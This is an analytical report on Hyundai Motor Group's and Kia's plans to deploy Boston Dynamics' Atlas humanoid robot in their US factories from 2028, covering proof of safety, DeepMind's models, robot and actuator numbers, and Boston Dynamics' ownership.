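Hyundai Motor Group set out three stages for Atlas. The robot is to start sequencing parts in 2028, first at the Metaplant, and to assemble components by 2030. The Group gave no date for the third stage, in which Atlas would take on jobs with repetitive motions, heavy loads and "other complex operations". The Group said it would validate one process at a time and begin with those that have "proven safety and quality benefits".

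The Group didn't give detailed reasons for this order, but it makes technical sense, since mistakes do less harm in a sorting area than on the line. Durbin added that the work is repetitive enough to be achievable soon, but varied enough to force Boston Dynamics to build tools it can use elsewhere. Atlas has to handle many versions of a part, follow orders from the factory's software, and cope when a bin is empty or a part has no barcode. An assembly robot would have to do all of this and also press parts together with the right force, at a pace set by the line.

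The plan leaves heavy loads to the last stage, which is odd because Atlas is already strong. Durbin wants early customers to use it for heavy lifting, and its planned first job at the Metaplant includes handling heavy boxes. The Group may have meant heavy parts on the assembly line, where a 90 kg robot holding a 30 kg part could topple onto someone working nearby.

### What would count as proof

The Group did not define "proven safety and quality benefits", so it can decide later what counts. A reasonable test would compare Atlas with the people who do the job now, on the same parts and over the same period.

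Quality is fairly easy to measure in parts sequencing because each slot holds either the right part or the wrong one. As a hypothetical example, if workers put one part in a thousand in the wrong slot, the Group would need about 3,000 picks in a row without an error to be 95% confident that Atlas does better. At one pick every 30 seconds, that would take 25 hours, so the test is practical. The trial would also have to include difficult cases, such as damaged packaging and nearly empty bins, to represent the whole job.

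Safety is much harder to prove because injuries are rare. The robots could plausibly spare workers back strain from lifting boxes, but the Group would also have to show that they don't cause new injuries. If the current job causes three injuries per 200,000 hours of work, which is roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year, showing with the same confidence that the robots cause fewer would take about 200,000 robot-hours without an injury. Ten robots working day and night would need more than two years to reach that total. The Group can't realistically gather that evidence before the first deployment in 2028, so it will have to rely on near misses, deliberate tests of how the robot stops and falls, and an analysis of what could go wrong.

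For component assembly by 2030, the Group would need a new set of measurements. A tool can record how tightly it has turned a bolt, but a clip can look closed without being fully inserted, so someone might have to tug on a sample of them. The robot would also have to finish within the station's cycle time, the time allowed for one repetition of the task. For heavy work near people, the crucial test would be whether Atlas can stop safely while carrying a load.

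Durbin described a more concrete commercial hurdle than the Group's phrase. Before a customer relies on Atlas, the robot should pass site acceptance testing, which is a trial in the customer's own building, and reach the required throughput. She said in June that she was comfortable with 2028, and that Boston Dynamics could already run pilots but preferred to wait until the robot could do harder work. Her confidence deserves some weight because she knows the product well, but she also has a commercial interest in it.

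### What Google DeepMind adds

Google bought Boston Dynamics in 2013 and sold it to SoftBank several years later. The two companies were in contact again by March 2025, ten months before CES, when Axios' *Google looks to give AI its arms and legs* (2025) listed Boston Dynamics among the early testers of DeepMind's robot models. That November, Boston Dynamics' former chief technology officer, Aaron Saunders, announced that he was joining DeepMind.

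Under the new partnership, Boston Dynamics provides Atlas and expertise in controlling the robot. DeepMind provides Gemini Robotics, a family of vision-language-action models built on its general-purpose AI model, Gemini. Boston Dynamics (2026) said the research would take place at both companies and car manufacturing would be the first application.

The network that controlled Atlas in 2025 could follow written instructions, but it had learned mainly from recordings of robots at work. Gemini Robotics models are built on a model that has also learned from large amounts of text and images, so they can connect words with objects and ideas that appear in no robot recording. In one of Google's 2025 demonstrations, a robot followed an instruction to dunk a miniature basketball through a hoop, a task it had not been trained to do.

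A factory robot might be told to take an undamaged roof moulding from a bin. The operators' demonstrations may include very few damaged mouldings, but the general model was trained on many pictures of cracked and dented things. If what it learned from them carries over, the demonstrations only have to teach the robot how to grasp and place the part. DeepMind is working on this problem because real-world data is expensive to collect. According to Crowe (2026), in *Boston Dynamics, Google reunite on next-gen Atlas humanoid*, DeepMind's head of robotics, Carolina Parada, said it was exploring ways for Atlas to learn without seeing every object beforehand.

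Such a model could also help when a job doesn't go to plan. Asia Business Daily's *Strategic Partnership with Google DeepMind* (2026) gives the example of sorting waste, where one model works out the local recycling rules and another controls the fingers. In parts sequencing, the first model might detect an empty bin and have the robot report a shortage, while a robot that only copied movements might keep reaching into it.

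Parada said that robots could learn almost any task that people can consistently demonstrate by teleoperation, but that they remain limited on tasks that require sensors they lack. The production Atlas has touch sensors in its fingers and palms, which removes one obstacle to jobs such as plugging in a connector, although a network still has to learn how to use them.

DeepMind's July 2026 model could control a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Its dexterity still lagged behind (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*). The next version, announced in November, was meant to improve dexterity and reliability (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*).

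Hyundai Mobis makes Atlas's actuators, the motor units that drive its joints, and Hyundai Glovis handles logistics. Nvidia provides computing infrastructure and simulation software. Hyundai Motor and Kia contribute factories, process control and production data. So in January, Kia's part in the plan was to help train the robot, and the Group had not yet named a Kia factory that would use it.

### Customers, output and price

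Boston Dynamics had promised all of its 2026 robots to Hyundai Motor Group and Google DeepMind, as one of its vice presidents confirmed in TechFinitive's *Our goal is to deliver an intelligent, adaptable humanoid robot*. Hyundai's fleet was to go to the Group's Robotics Metaplant Application Center (RMAC), a site for training and testing robots that was due to open that year. Because Hyundai is Boston Dynamics' majority owner and DeepMind is its research partner, these orders are weak evidence of demand from ordinary buyers. Boston Dynamics planned to add other customers in early 2027, but Durbin said in June that customer pilots would start in 2028. The earlier date may refer to customers who help train the robot before it does useful work for them.

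In August 2025, before the production Atlas was unveiled, Hyundai Motor Group (2025) raised its planned US investment for 2025 to 2028 to $26 billion and said it would build a US robotics facility with a capacity of 30,000 units a year. At CES in January 2026, it said it aimed to have a production system capable of that output by 2028.

Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026) reported the plan as 30,000 Atlas robots a year, made at the Metaplant. The Group promised less in its release. It referred to "robot units", which could include Spot and Stretch, did not say where the factory would be, and gave a figure for the factory's maximum output. Durbin later said that Hyundai had committed to building 30,000 Atlas robots a year from 2030. Whether it can do so depends on orders and costs that the Group had not disclosed in January.

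Neither company gave a price. The Group plans to offer robots by subscription, with maintenance and software updates included, so that customers avoid a large upfront payment. Boston Dynamics predicted that most customers would see a return on their investment within two years, but outsiders could not check that without a price or a figure for the robot's working speed.

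## April and May 2026: what Kia announced for its Georgia plant

On 9 April 2026, at its yearly investor event in Seoul, Kia gave the first date for using Atlas at one of its own factories. Song opened the event, and Zachary Jackowski, by then Boston Dynamics' chief product and technology officer, presented the robot plans. In March, The Korean Car Blog's *Hyundai Motor Group to Reveal Physical AI Roadmap* had called it highly unusual for Group-level speakers to present at a Kia event.

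Kia's press release doesn't make it entirely clear which company is committing to deploy Atlas. In the summary at the top, Kia presents the deployment as its own. Further down, Kia writes that Boston Dynamics plans to use the robot in both Georgia factories, and that Kia's role is to prepare its American operations for it.

### What the announcement commits the companies to

| Plan | Date | Left undefined |
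|---|---|---|
| "Full-scale deployment" begins at the Metaplant | 2028 | How many robots count as full scale |
| "Phased expansion" to Kia AutoLand Georgia | Second half of 2029 | Size and length of the phases |
| Expansion to other Group factories worldwide | None | Which factories |
| First use in 16 core manufacturing processes | None | Which processes |
| Software-Defined Factory rollout in Kia's US operations | None | Cost and completion date |

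The dates are for the start of the work. Kia would meet the West Point date whether it had a handful of robots or several hundred sorting parts there in December 2029. The term "full-scale" applies only to the Metaplant.

In July 2025, an unnamed industry source said that whether Atlas also went to Hyundai's electric-car plant in Ulsan and Kia's in Gwangmyeong, both in South Korea, would depend on early results at the Metaplant, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *현대차, 보스턴다이내믹스 ‘아틀라스’ 로봇 10월 조지아 공장에 첫 투입*. Nine months later, Kia instead named its plant in West Point, Georgia, as the second site, without explaining the choice.

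Kia's *2026 CEO Investor Day* slides (2026) include a deployment chart that runs from 2027 to beyond 2034. For both parts sequencing and assembly, the robots go to the Metaplant first, then to West Point and the rest of the world. Boston Dynamics had completed a sequencing trial in 2025 and had a sequencing pilot in progress at the Metaplant, while a trial of assembly work seems to have still been at the planning stage.

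The slide on the 2025 trial lists "90%+ reliability" with large parts, complex packaging and changing surroundings. This is the only performance figure for Atlas in the presentation, and Boston Dynamics did not define it. If it means that at least nine picks in ten succeeded without help, a robot that picks a part every 30 seconds would fail up to 12 times an hour. At a 90% success rate, it would fill a ten-part cart without a failure about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), compared with about 90% of the time at a 99% success rate.

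That is a respectable result for a first trial in a working factory, but someone would have to fix a problem every five minutes. Jackowski had argued a year earlier that a robot needing frequent help isn't valuable. The figure may measure something else, such as the share of time the robot was running.

### The 16 processes

Kia did not name the 16 processes in the press release, and they aren't listed on the slides. The plan sounds firmer in the release, which refers to an "initial, selective application" of Atlas to 16 core processes. The slides describe them as 16 "high-value task opportunities" that the Group has identified, which leaves open whether it will pursue them.

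The 16 tasks are also for the Group as a whole, not specifically for West Point. The slide is headed "Atlas at HMG Plants" and lists them alongside a demand for more than 25,000 robots. That is an average of over 1,500 robots per task, so each task must be a kind of work that many factories share, such as sorting exterior parts, rather than a single station on one line. Neither document commits Kia to using Atlas for all 16 tasks in Georgia.

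The slides put parts sequencing first, followed by more general assembly work. Sequencing is therefore almost certainly among the 16, perhaps several times for different groups of parts. Any fuller list would be guesswork.

### Demand and data from the Group's own factories

In the press release, Kia named three strategies it is pursuing with Boston Dynamics. One is to place robots in Hyundai Motor Group's factories around the world, which gives Boston Dynamics both a buyer and a source of training data. In slides for a separate investor event in May, the Group said it was starting with industry because factories are repeatable environments with repetitive tasks, and because the return on a robot is easy to calculate (Hyundai Motor Group, 2026).

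Boston Dynamics expects to collect "millions of hours" of data within five years. Even one million hours would be nearly 600 times the 1,700 hours that Toyota Research Institute used to pretrain its network on two fixed arms. A robot working two eight-hour shifts on 250 days a year produces 4,000 hours, so 250 robots could supply a million hours in a year. The target looks reachable once the robots are at work, but difficult before then, because an operator recording demonstrations full time would add at most about 2,000 hours a year.

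But those hours are not equally useful. A robot that has already learned to pick up a roof rack gains little from doing it another hundred thousand times. Large numbers of robots help mainly because they encounter more unusual cases, such as a collapsed box or two parts stuck together.

Hyundai Motor Group could start collecting data before 2028 at RMAC, its robot training centre at the Metaplant. The centre began pilot operations in June and was in full operation by September, according to *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026).

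### Whose $500 million?

The second strategy is to strengthen the robots' AI with more than $500 million for computing infrastructure and staff, and through the partnerships with Google DeepMind and Nvidia. Claims Journal reported that Kia would invest this money, but Kia's own documents don't support that.

The press release includes the sum in a list of Kia and Boston Dynamics' joint activities but does not identify who pays. In Boston Dynamics' part of the presentation, the slides list "$500M+ invested" among the company's advantages over its competitors. The past tense suggests that at least some of the money had already been spent. This is probably spending at Boston Dynamics, which Kia may have helped to fund through its indirect stake in the company, but neither document specifies what share, if any, Kia funded. The $100 million robotics and AI centre in Massachusetts that Boston Dynamics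 (2026) announced in June may or may not be part of the same total.

Even if Kia paid the full $500 million, it would make little difference to the company's finances. At the exchange rate in Kia's 2026 plan, 1,370 won to the dollar, $500 million is about 685 billion won, or 1.4% of the 49 trillion won that Kia plans to invest by 2030.

### Scale through Hyundai Mobis and the supply chain

The third strategy is to make the robots cheaper by building many of them with the help of the Group's suppliers. Hyundai Mobis is working with Boston Dynamics on the next generation of Atlas's actuators. Each robot needs dozens of these motor units, so the factory that makes them can spread its tooling costs over many units even while there are few robots. The Group also buys steel, bearings, cameras and electronics for millions of cars, which should get Boston Dynamics better prices than a robot maker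 could negotiate alone.

The three strategies depend on each other. Low cost requires large orders, factories will place large orders only for capable robots, and the robots need factory data to become capable. A start-up would have to find outside customers willing to buy expensive machines that can't yet do much. Boston Dynamics has the advantage of an owner that can place the orders anyway, but the Group could also keep buying robots that an independent factory manager would have sent back.

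### Preparing West Point with software

Kia said it would extend its Software-Defined Factory programme across its American manufacturing to deploy Atlas faster.

To fill a cart, Atlas needs information on which cars are coming and in what order, which part each one takes, and where those parts are. It must also report each part it has placed, request a new box when one runs out, and stop when the production order changes. A person can manage with a printed list and by talking to the forklift driver, but Atlas needs machine-readable data from systems whose records match. If the stock system shows twelve roof racks in a bin that is actually empty, a person would look around for them, but a robot may need someone to come and look.

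Once the connections exist, Kia could also move a robot to another cart when a delivery is late, or install an improved skill on every robot overnight. Managers could compare error rates between shifts.

Automotive Manufacturing Solutions describes the Metaplant as a software-defined factory (SDF), and the Group designed it that way. West Point opened 15 years earlier, so Kia has to add much of this technology to a plant that is already building cars. Boston Dynamics' chart links faster adoption of robots at West Point to "larger SDF & infra investments". It is unclear what these investments are larger than, and Kia didn't publish an amount. But the phrase suggests that West Point needs more preparation than making room for the robots, and the 2029 date may depend as much on this work as on Atlas.

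### Simple jobs or hard ones?

Reports from April and May seem to contradict each other about what Atlas will do first. In April, Claims Journal reported that the robot would begin with "simple manufacturing tasks" before moving to more valuable ones. Miami Herald's *Kia to deploy Atlas robots first in toughest factory jobs* (2026) reported that Song told investors in Singapore and Hong Kong in May that Kia would use Atlas first in difficult and physically demanding assembly work.

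The May report relied on unnamed industry sources, and its account of the first tasks is a paraphrase translated from Korean. Kia used neither description in its press release. It planned to start with tasks the technology had already been proven to do and to expand as the robot learned.

The reports contradict each other much less if "difficult" means difficult for a person. Taking 25 kg boxes off a low shelf all day is hard on a person's back but fairly simple for Atlas, because the boxes are rigid and the robot is strong. Plugging in a cable is easy for a person but hard for a robot. Unloading and sorting heavy parts is simple for a robot and demanding for a person, so both reports could be describing that work.

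Sorting is different from assembling components, which the Group doesn't expect Atlas to do until 2030. If Song meant assembly, he was either describing a later stage or promising that Atlas would do harder work at West Point than Boston Dynamics had yet tried. Boston Dynamics' roadmap also begins with repetitive tasks, followed by straining tasks and then heavy objects, which is nearly the reverse of starting with the toughest jobs.

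The slides are more reliable on this point because Boston Dynamics prepared them and they match the plan for the Metaplant. West Point's first robots will probably sort parts. Kia has good reason to choose large, awkward parts, because that would spare its workers some of the worst lifting without requiring fine dexterity. By the time these robots arrive, Atlas should have been sorting parts at the Metaplant for at least six months and possibly for almost two years.

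### Will what works at the Metaplant work at West Point?

Song also gave investors a reason to expect the robots to spread quickly. He argued that Kia's factories have the same production systems and structures, so once Atlas can do a process in one plant, "it can be applied the same way at other plants". The Korean Car Blog's *Kia to Deploy Boston Dynamics’ Humanoid Robot 'Atlas' to U.S. Plants* (2026) gives a similar account, drawing on the Korean newspaper ETNews.

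Carmakers do organise their plants alike, and all of them have workers who pick parts and put them in order. The robot's skills are also unusually easy to move, because Boston Dynamics can copy a trained network to any number of robots, whereas a plant that transfers an experienced worker loses that person. The hardware, spare parts and maintenance routines carry over too, along with much of what engineers have learned about how the robot fails.

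The petrol and hybrid Sportages that the two Georgia plants build probably share many body and interior parts, so Atlas should already have handled some of the parts it picks up in 2029.

But "the same" is too strong for these two factories.

| | Metaplant | West Point |
|---|---|---|
| Production began | 2024 | 2009 |
| Cars on the assembly line move by | Self-driving sleds | Fixed conveyors |
| Models in mid-2026 | Ioniq 5, Ioniq 9, Sportage Hybrid | Telluride, Sorento, Sportage, EV6, EV9 |
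| Factory software | Software-defined from the start | Rollout under way or still to come |

At Kia's new van plant in Hwaseong, South Korea, guided vehicles carry the bodies around the floor, according to *로봇이 나르고 데이터가 조립한다* (이, 2026), which describes a visit in September. *사람 손 남은 자동차 공장···피지컬 AI가 이마저 넘을까* (권, 2026) reports that only 27% of the assembly work there is automated and that people still fit the soft, flexible parts.

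Because of these differences, sorting should transfer much more easily than assembly. Conveyors have little effect on a robot that fills carts in a side area, but a robot that fits parts to a car has to match the car's movement and reach it from whatever space the line leaves free.

Even for sorting, small differences could cause trouble. A supplier may pack the same roof rack in a deeper box for West Point, or the light may fall differently on shiny plastic. Toyota Research Institute's networks did worse on most tasks when Barreiros and colleagues changed the objects or the surroundings, although pretraining reduced the drop. Many of the parts will also be new to the robot, because Kia plans to be able to build 180,000 Tellurides a year, more than half of West Point's published capacity, and the Metaplant doesn't build that car.

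Suppose Atlas has learned to sort Sportage roof racks at the Metaplant and Kia wants it to do the same at West Point. Staff would first connect the robot to West Point's production orders and give it a map of the sorting area. They would then install the neural network trained at the Metaplant and run a few hundred test picks. If most of the failures involved the deeper box, an operator would record demonstrations with that box, and engineers would retrain and retest the network. Kia would also need to check safety at the new site, since people and forklifts there cross the robot's path in different places.

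This is quicker than starting from nothing. How much it saves depends on how the costs divide between teaching the robot and preparing the building. Call the cost of teaching a task for the first time T and the cost of preparing a site S. If the second plant needs only a fraction r of the original teaching, then

first plant: T + S
second plant: rT + S

These estimates assume r is a quarter, a guess in line with the data reduction Toyota Research Institute measured from pretraining. If teaching and preparation cost the same, the second plant costs about 38% less than the first. If preparation costs three times as much as teaching, the saving falls to about 19%. The mention of "larger" investment at West Point suggests that the preparation cost, S, is considerable there, and copying a network doesn't reduce it.

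Song's claim is a reasonable forecast for one kind of job, but it doesn't describe the factories well. He was more cautious about timing. According to The Korean Car Blog, he said the Group would use the robots "in large numbers at the U.S. plants for one to two years" to gather data and make sure they are safe. If the one to two years start in 2028, other countries would get Atlas in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. If they start only once West Point has its robots, the earliest date would be late 2030 or 2031.

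### Robots in Kia's investment plan

Kia also told investors that it plans to invest 49 trillion won (about $36 billion) from 2026 to 2030, up from 42 trillion won in its previous five-year plan. Financial News' *Kia Aims to Lead the Future Mobility Market* (2026) called the amount a record.

Of the new total, 21 trillion won is for what Kia calls future businesses, which include robotics, electric cars, self-driving technology and smart factories. Kia did not give a separate figure for robotics. The previous plan had 19 trillion won for the same category, so only 2 trillion of the extra 7 trillion won is going to future businesses, and their share of the total fell from 45% to 43%.

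Kia also lowered its target for annual electric car sales by 2030. The target was 1.6 million in Kia's *2024 CEO Investor Day* (2024), 1.26 million in Kia (2025), and 1 million in April 2026. Kia raised its hybrid target slightly, to 1.1 million, and trimmed its overall target from 4.19 million cars to 4.13 million. A factory that has to switch between petrol, hybrid and electric models as demand changes has more use for flexible machines. On its slides, Boston Dynamics listed a more flexible manufacturing process among the benefits of Atlas, along with the direct return on investment.

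Kia's operating margin in 2025 was 8.0%. According to its finance chief's slides, it would have been 10.7% without American tariffs. On revenue of 114.1 trillion won, the difference is about 3.1 trillion won, or a quarter of the operating profit Kia would otherwise have made.

The tariff rate that Kia faced in April is harder to establish from the press coverage. The Next Web's *Kia cuts EV target, confirms electric pickup* (2026) reported that 25% tariffs on South Korean imports took effect on the day of the event. The same article says Kia based its 2026 forecast on a 15% rate, which had replaced the 25% rate under an agreement in late 2025. If the 25% rate had just returned, the forecast would already have been out of date when Kia presented it. The article may have confused the date with 9 April 2025, when a 25% tariff on South Korean goods briefly took effect. Kia's press release gives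 no rate. It lists tariffs among several factors, including sales incentives and exchange rates, that Kia expected to cost it 2.4 trillion won more in 2026 than in 2025.

At either rate, Kia has a strong reason to build more cars in the United States, where it wants to sell 1.02 million in 2030. West Point can build about 340,000 a year, and 40% of the Metaplant's planned output would add 232,000. Together the two plants would cover about 56% of the target, and Kia would have to import the other 450,000 or so unless it expands further. Kia also plans a hybrid pickup for North America, but Song did not say where Kia would build it. High tariffs on imported pickups have led most other carmakers to build theirs in the United States.

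Kia expects smart factories to help raise its margin to 10% by 2030. But Atlas will reach West Point in the second half of 2029 at the earliest, and in phases, so it would have at most 18 months to affect that result. In the first of those months the robots are more likely to cost money than save it, so Kia will have to rely on car sales to meet the target. Kia did not present Atlas as a response to tariffs, and the robots will arrive too late to help much with them.

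### What Kia did not say

Kia did not say how many robots West Point will get. The 25,000 robots on the slides are for the whole Group, and there is no breakdown by factory in any document. Kia also did not give the price of a robot or the cost of adapting the plant, so investors could not work out whether the project would pay for itself. In May, Song told investors that Kia had not yet decided whether to take part in producing humanoids.

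Kia also did not say what would happen to the jobs of the people who now sort parts at West Point. In the release, it promises better safety, quality and productivity. Higher productivity can mean more cars from the same workforce or the same number of cars from fewer people, a difference that matters to the plant's more than 3,200 employees. Kia plans to sell more cars in America, so it could keep the same workforce and build more, but it made no commitment either way.

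Kia also set no conditions for going ahead at West Point. It stated no error rate, speed or safety record that Atlas must first reach at the Metaplant, and no date by which it will decide. In January the Group had at least tied Atlas's progress to "proven safety and quality benefits", though that phrase is loose. The slides end with a standard legal notice that actual results may differ from the forecasts, for reasons that include strikes, and that Kia does not commit to updating them, so late robots would not break any promise to investors.

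## How many robots, who owns the maker and what a robot must cost, May to October 2026

The only robot count in Kia's April slides is demand for more than 25,000 robots across the whole Group. Hyundai Motor Group repeated the number to American investors in May, and some later reports added a place or date that the Group had never given.

### Where the 25,000 robots would go

Hyundai Motor and Boston Dynamics were the only Korean participants invited to a J.P. Morgan technology conference in Boston, according to Financial News' *Hyundai Motor Company and Boston Dynamics to Attend J.P. Morgan Conference* (2026). In its slides for the conference, dated 19 May, Hyundai Motor Group listed "25,000+ Units of Captive Demand", meaning demand from its own companies, under the headings of sequencing and assembly work. The Group gave no country or year for this demand. 송 (2026), in *로보틱스 사업에 대한 미국 IR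 내용 정리*, a note for the broker Hana Securities, also read the figure as demand inside the Group, which has 139 factories. Hana recommends buying shares in Hyundai Motor, Kia and Hyundai Mobis, so it has an interest in a large number, but its summary matches the slides.

Some headlines described the plan less accurately. FOX 13 News' *Hyundai to send 25,000 Atlas robots to the US* (2026) places all the robots in one country. eWeek's *Hyundai Plans 25,000 ‘Atlas’ Humanoid Robots for Factories by 2028* (2026) has them all at work by that year, although the article itself describes a gradual rollout. In September, Lee reported that the robots would go to Hyundai and Kia lines around the world "over the next few years". Byun's *Will Europe become next proving ground for Hyundai’s Atlas robot?* (2026) reported that the Group was considering its Czech plant as a site. So the plan is for more than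 25,000 robots worldwide, starting in 2028, with no end date.

The 2028 version was never plausible. Former employees said Boston Dynamics was making about four Atlas robots a month early in the year (Jones, 2026, *C-suite exodus at Boston Dynamics*). At that rate, building 25,000 would take more than 500 years. Boston Dynamics replied that it was switching from the prototype to the production version and quickly expanding capacity, but the factory meant to mass-produce the robots will not open until 2028.

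The first job can also use only a limited number of robots. Goldman Sachs estimated that Hyundai and Kia have about 90,000 manufacturing workers, with 10% in sequencing and 40% in final assembly, as Shin reported in *'100 Million' Possible Once Atlas Mass Production Begins in Earnest* (2026). That makes roughly 9,000 people who sort parts and 36,000 who assemble cars.

If each robot works two shifts, twice the hours of one employee, 4,500 robots working at human speed could do all the sequencing at both carmakers. At half speed, it would take 9,000. Most of the 25,000 robots must therefore be meant for other Group companies or for assembly, which Atlas is not due to start until 2030.

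By the same arithmetic, 25,000 robots working two shifts at half a person's speed would do the work of 25,000 people, more than half of the workers Goldman counts in sequencing and final assembly. Neither company has presented the number of robots in those terms.

### Who would buy the rest?

The Group's other large figure is a production capacity of 30,000 robots a year. At that rate, a factory would meet the Group's entire stated demand of 25,000 robots in ten months. eWeek comes close to concluding that the Group will keep 25,000 robots and sell 5,000, but that would treat the 25,000 total as an annual figure.

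After that, the Group would mainly need replacements. If a robot lasts five years, a fleet of 25,000 needs 5,000 new ones a year, which leaves 25,000 a year for other customers. Goldman called the 30,000 target not overly ambitious in the short term, given how many people Hyundai and Kia employ. That may hold for the first year or two of full output, but it is unclear who would buy the robots in the fourth year.

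Some of the 30,000 robots will not be Atlases. In its May slides, the Group described the factory as a "Mass Production Facility for Diverse Robots", with a 2028 launch and an initial capacity of 30,000 units a year. It is less clear when the factory will reach that output. Chung gave 2030 in April, according to Asia Business Daily's *Euisun Chung* (2026), and Aya Durbin of Boston Dynamics later gave the same year. The dates are consistent if the plant opens in 2028 and takes until 2030 to reach full capacity.

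Investors hoped to learn more at Hyundai Motor's own investor day on 26 August. 김 (2026), in *'아틀라스' 상용화 청사진 제자리...현대차 "2028년 HMGMA 배치"만 재확인*, complained that the company had only reconfirmed its existing plan. Hyundai Motor (2026) did include one new idea about sales, quoting its chief executive, José Muñoz, as saying that the company's car dealers could potentially distribute robots and that its finance arm, Hyundai Capital, was exploring whether to lend customers the money to buy them. Dealers know how to sell and service machines, but few have installed one in a customer's production line.

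The most likely first customers are companies that already use Spot. Boston Dynamics told investors in May that it had more than 500 customers in over 40 countries, including the chipmakers GlobalFoundries, Intel, Micron and Texas Instruments. GlobalFoundries has since agreed to test Atlas from 2027, as 권 reported on 19 November in *현대차 아틀라스, 반도체 공장 간다···로봇 사업 외연 확장* (2026). The plan needs this kind of outside interest, but a test is much less than an order for thousands of robots.

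For comparison, Goldman forecasts that South Korea will have about 20,000 humanoids of all makes in use by 2030. It expects worldwide production involving Korean companies, including those that only supply parts, to reach about 74,000. If all 30,000 robots were Atlases, they would make up about 40% of that production.

### Do the actuator numbers add up?

FOX 13 News and eWeek reported that the Group would make more than 300,000 actuators a year in the United States. The Group's own May slides give a higher figure, "350,000 + units/year", as the capacity of an actuator factory due to open in 2028.

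Neither number is enough for 30,000 Atlases. How many robots each would cover depends on the number of actuators per robot. Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom, so it would need 56 actuators if each degree of freedom has its own from this factory. A rough guess of 30 leaves out most of the fingers. The lowest count, 23, is the number of large motors a Boston Dynamics engineer mentioned in the design webinar.

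| Actuators per Atlas | Robots from 300,000 | Robots from 350,000 | Actuators needed for 30,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | about 5,400 | about 6,300 | 1,680,000 |
| 30 | 10,000 | about 11,700 | 900,000 |
| 23 | about 13,000 | about 15,200 | 690,000 |

Even on the most favourable count, the factory could equip only about half the number of Atlases given in some reports. At 56 per robot, it would take four years to equip the Group's own 25,000.

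Having the robot factory also build simpler machines doesn't close the gap by itself. Spot has 12 leg motors, so a factory that built 30,000 Spots a year and no Atlases would use 360,000 actuators. Each Atlas built in place of a Spot would raise that total. Stretch has fewer joints, but the Group would have to build a great many Stretches to close the gap.

More actuator suppliers would help. Goldman noted that HL Mando, another Korean maker of steering and braking parts, has supplied actuators for four-legged robots in the United States since 2022 or 2023, with estimated sales of 15 billion won in 2025. Hyundai Mobis could also ship actuators from elsewhere. The Group may also expand the plant, since it lists "future component scale-up" among the plant's purposes.

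The best explanation is probably timing. If the Group doesn't expect to build 30,000 robots a year until 2030, it won't need 690,000 actuators in 2028. The 350,000 would then be a first stage, and early Atlas output would be well below 30,000 a year. A published expansion plan for the actuator factory, or a breakdown of the 30,000 across the three robots, would show whether this is right.

### Hyundai Mobis and the October supply plans

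Mobis agreed in January to supply the actuators for Atlas (Boston Dynamics, 2026). The work suits a car parts maker because an electric steering system and a robot's joint both combine a motor, gears and a control unit, and both have to move precisely for years without failing. In May, the Group laid out three stages for Mobis, from bringing the technology in-house to making it a competitive advantage. Mobis also owns part of Boston Dynamics.

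The Group had not chosen a site for the robot factory by the summer. In January, Axios had placed it at the Metaplant, but the Group's May slides give no location. On 28 July, 이데일리's *현대차그룹, 美 아틀라스 생산공장 부지 실사 진행…연내 확정 예상* (2026) reported that the Group was inspecting sites in several southeastern states, including Georgia, for a new company called Robotics America, and that a decision was expected by the end of the year. Georgia has an advantage because the first customers are there, but other states will presumably offer incentives too.

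The Group created a purchasing office for robot parts in May and added a strategy team called RX, for "Robotics Everything", in October, as 최 reported in *'로봇 3만대 시대 준비'⋯현대차그룹, 로봇 사업 체계 구체화* (2026). The purchasing office is to build the supply chain for Atlas and lower costs through joint buying. The Group did not disclose the RX team's size or exact duties, but people in the industry expect it to coordinate investment across the affiliates. Tsai (2026), in *Hyundai creates RX team to accelerate Atlas humanoid robot production*, described the team's purpose as overseeing robotics strategy worldwide.

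Hyundai Motor and Kia are to help set up mass production, according to 최, while Hyundai AutoEver, the Group's software company, connects the robots to the factories.

권 reported in *공급망 구축부터 고난도 작업까지···2030 아틀라스 청사진 나왔다* (2026) on 30 October that the Group wants the core parts ready for mass production in 2027, a year before the robots start work at the Metaplant. The Group is setting up the supply chain with Korean parts makers, but Boston Dynamics was still changing the robot's design in 2026. If a supplier tools up in 2027 for a part that changes in 2028, it has to pay for new tools, so the Group has to freeze the design soon or accept higher costs.

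### SoftBank sells its last shares

By 2026 SoftBank's stake in Boston Dynamics had shrunk to 9.65%. On 19 June, Reuters' *Hyundai to buy SoftBank's remaining stake in Boston Dynamics for $325 million* cited a report in the South Korean newspaper *Maeil Business*, which gave the price and said Hyundai Motor's board would vote on the purchase on 22 June.

Hyundai Motor Group confirmed the purchase on 16 July but did not give a price. SoftBank had used a put option, a contractual right to make the other side buy its shares. The Group said that its shareholders were "pursuing the acquisition" and still had to approve it and decide how to divide the shares. Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker* was therefore premature. Yang and Kim, in *Hyundai Motor Group to own Boston Dynamics in full*, cited local reports of a price of about 500 billion won ($335 million at the July exchange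 rate).

Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor chief to raise Boston Dynamics stake, fueling Nasdaq IPO prospect*, expected the remaining owners to divide SoftBank's shares in proportion to their existing stakes. The holding company HMG Global would then own 62.5% of Boston Dynamics, Chung 25% and Glovis 12.5%. Digital Today's *Hyundai Motor Group to buy SoftBank's remaining stake in Boston Dynamics* listed each company's earlier stake, which makes it possible to estimate Kia's new share.

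| Owner | Before | After a proportional split |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Motor, through HMG Global | 28% | about 31% |
| Chung | 22.6% | 25% |
| Kia, through HMG Global | 17.2% | about 19% |
| Hyundai Mobis, through HMG Global | 11.3% | about 12.5% |
| Hyundai Glovis | 11.25% | 12.5% |
| SoftBank | 9.65% | none |

Kia would pay roughly 95 billion won of the price if the owners of HMG Global also shared the cost in proportion. Chung would pay about 120 billion won himself.

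Chung would gain if Kia overpaid for Atlas, while Kia's other shareholders would lose. He would own a quarter of Boston Dynamics, which sells the robot, but he owns less than 2% of Kia. If Kia paid $10,000 too much for a robot, its shareholders would get about $1,900 back through their stake in Boston Dynamics and lose the other $8,100. Chung's share of that loss would be under $150, while his own stake in Boston Dynamics would gain $2,500. These figures ignore tax and his shares in other Group companies. There is no sign that Kia will overpay, but its independent directors have good reason to ask what Boston Dynamics would charge an outside customer.

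### A listing, and what Boston Dynamics is worth

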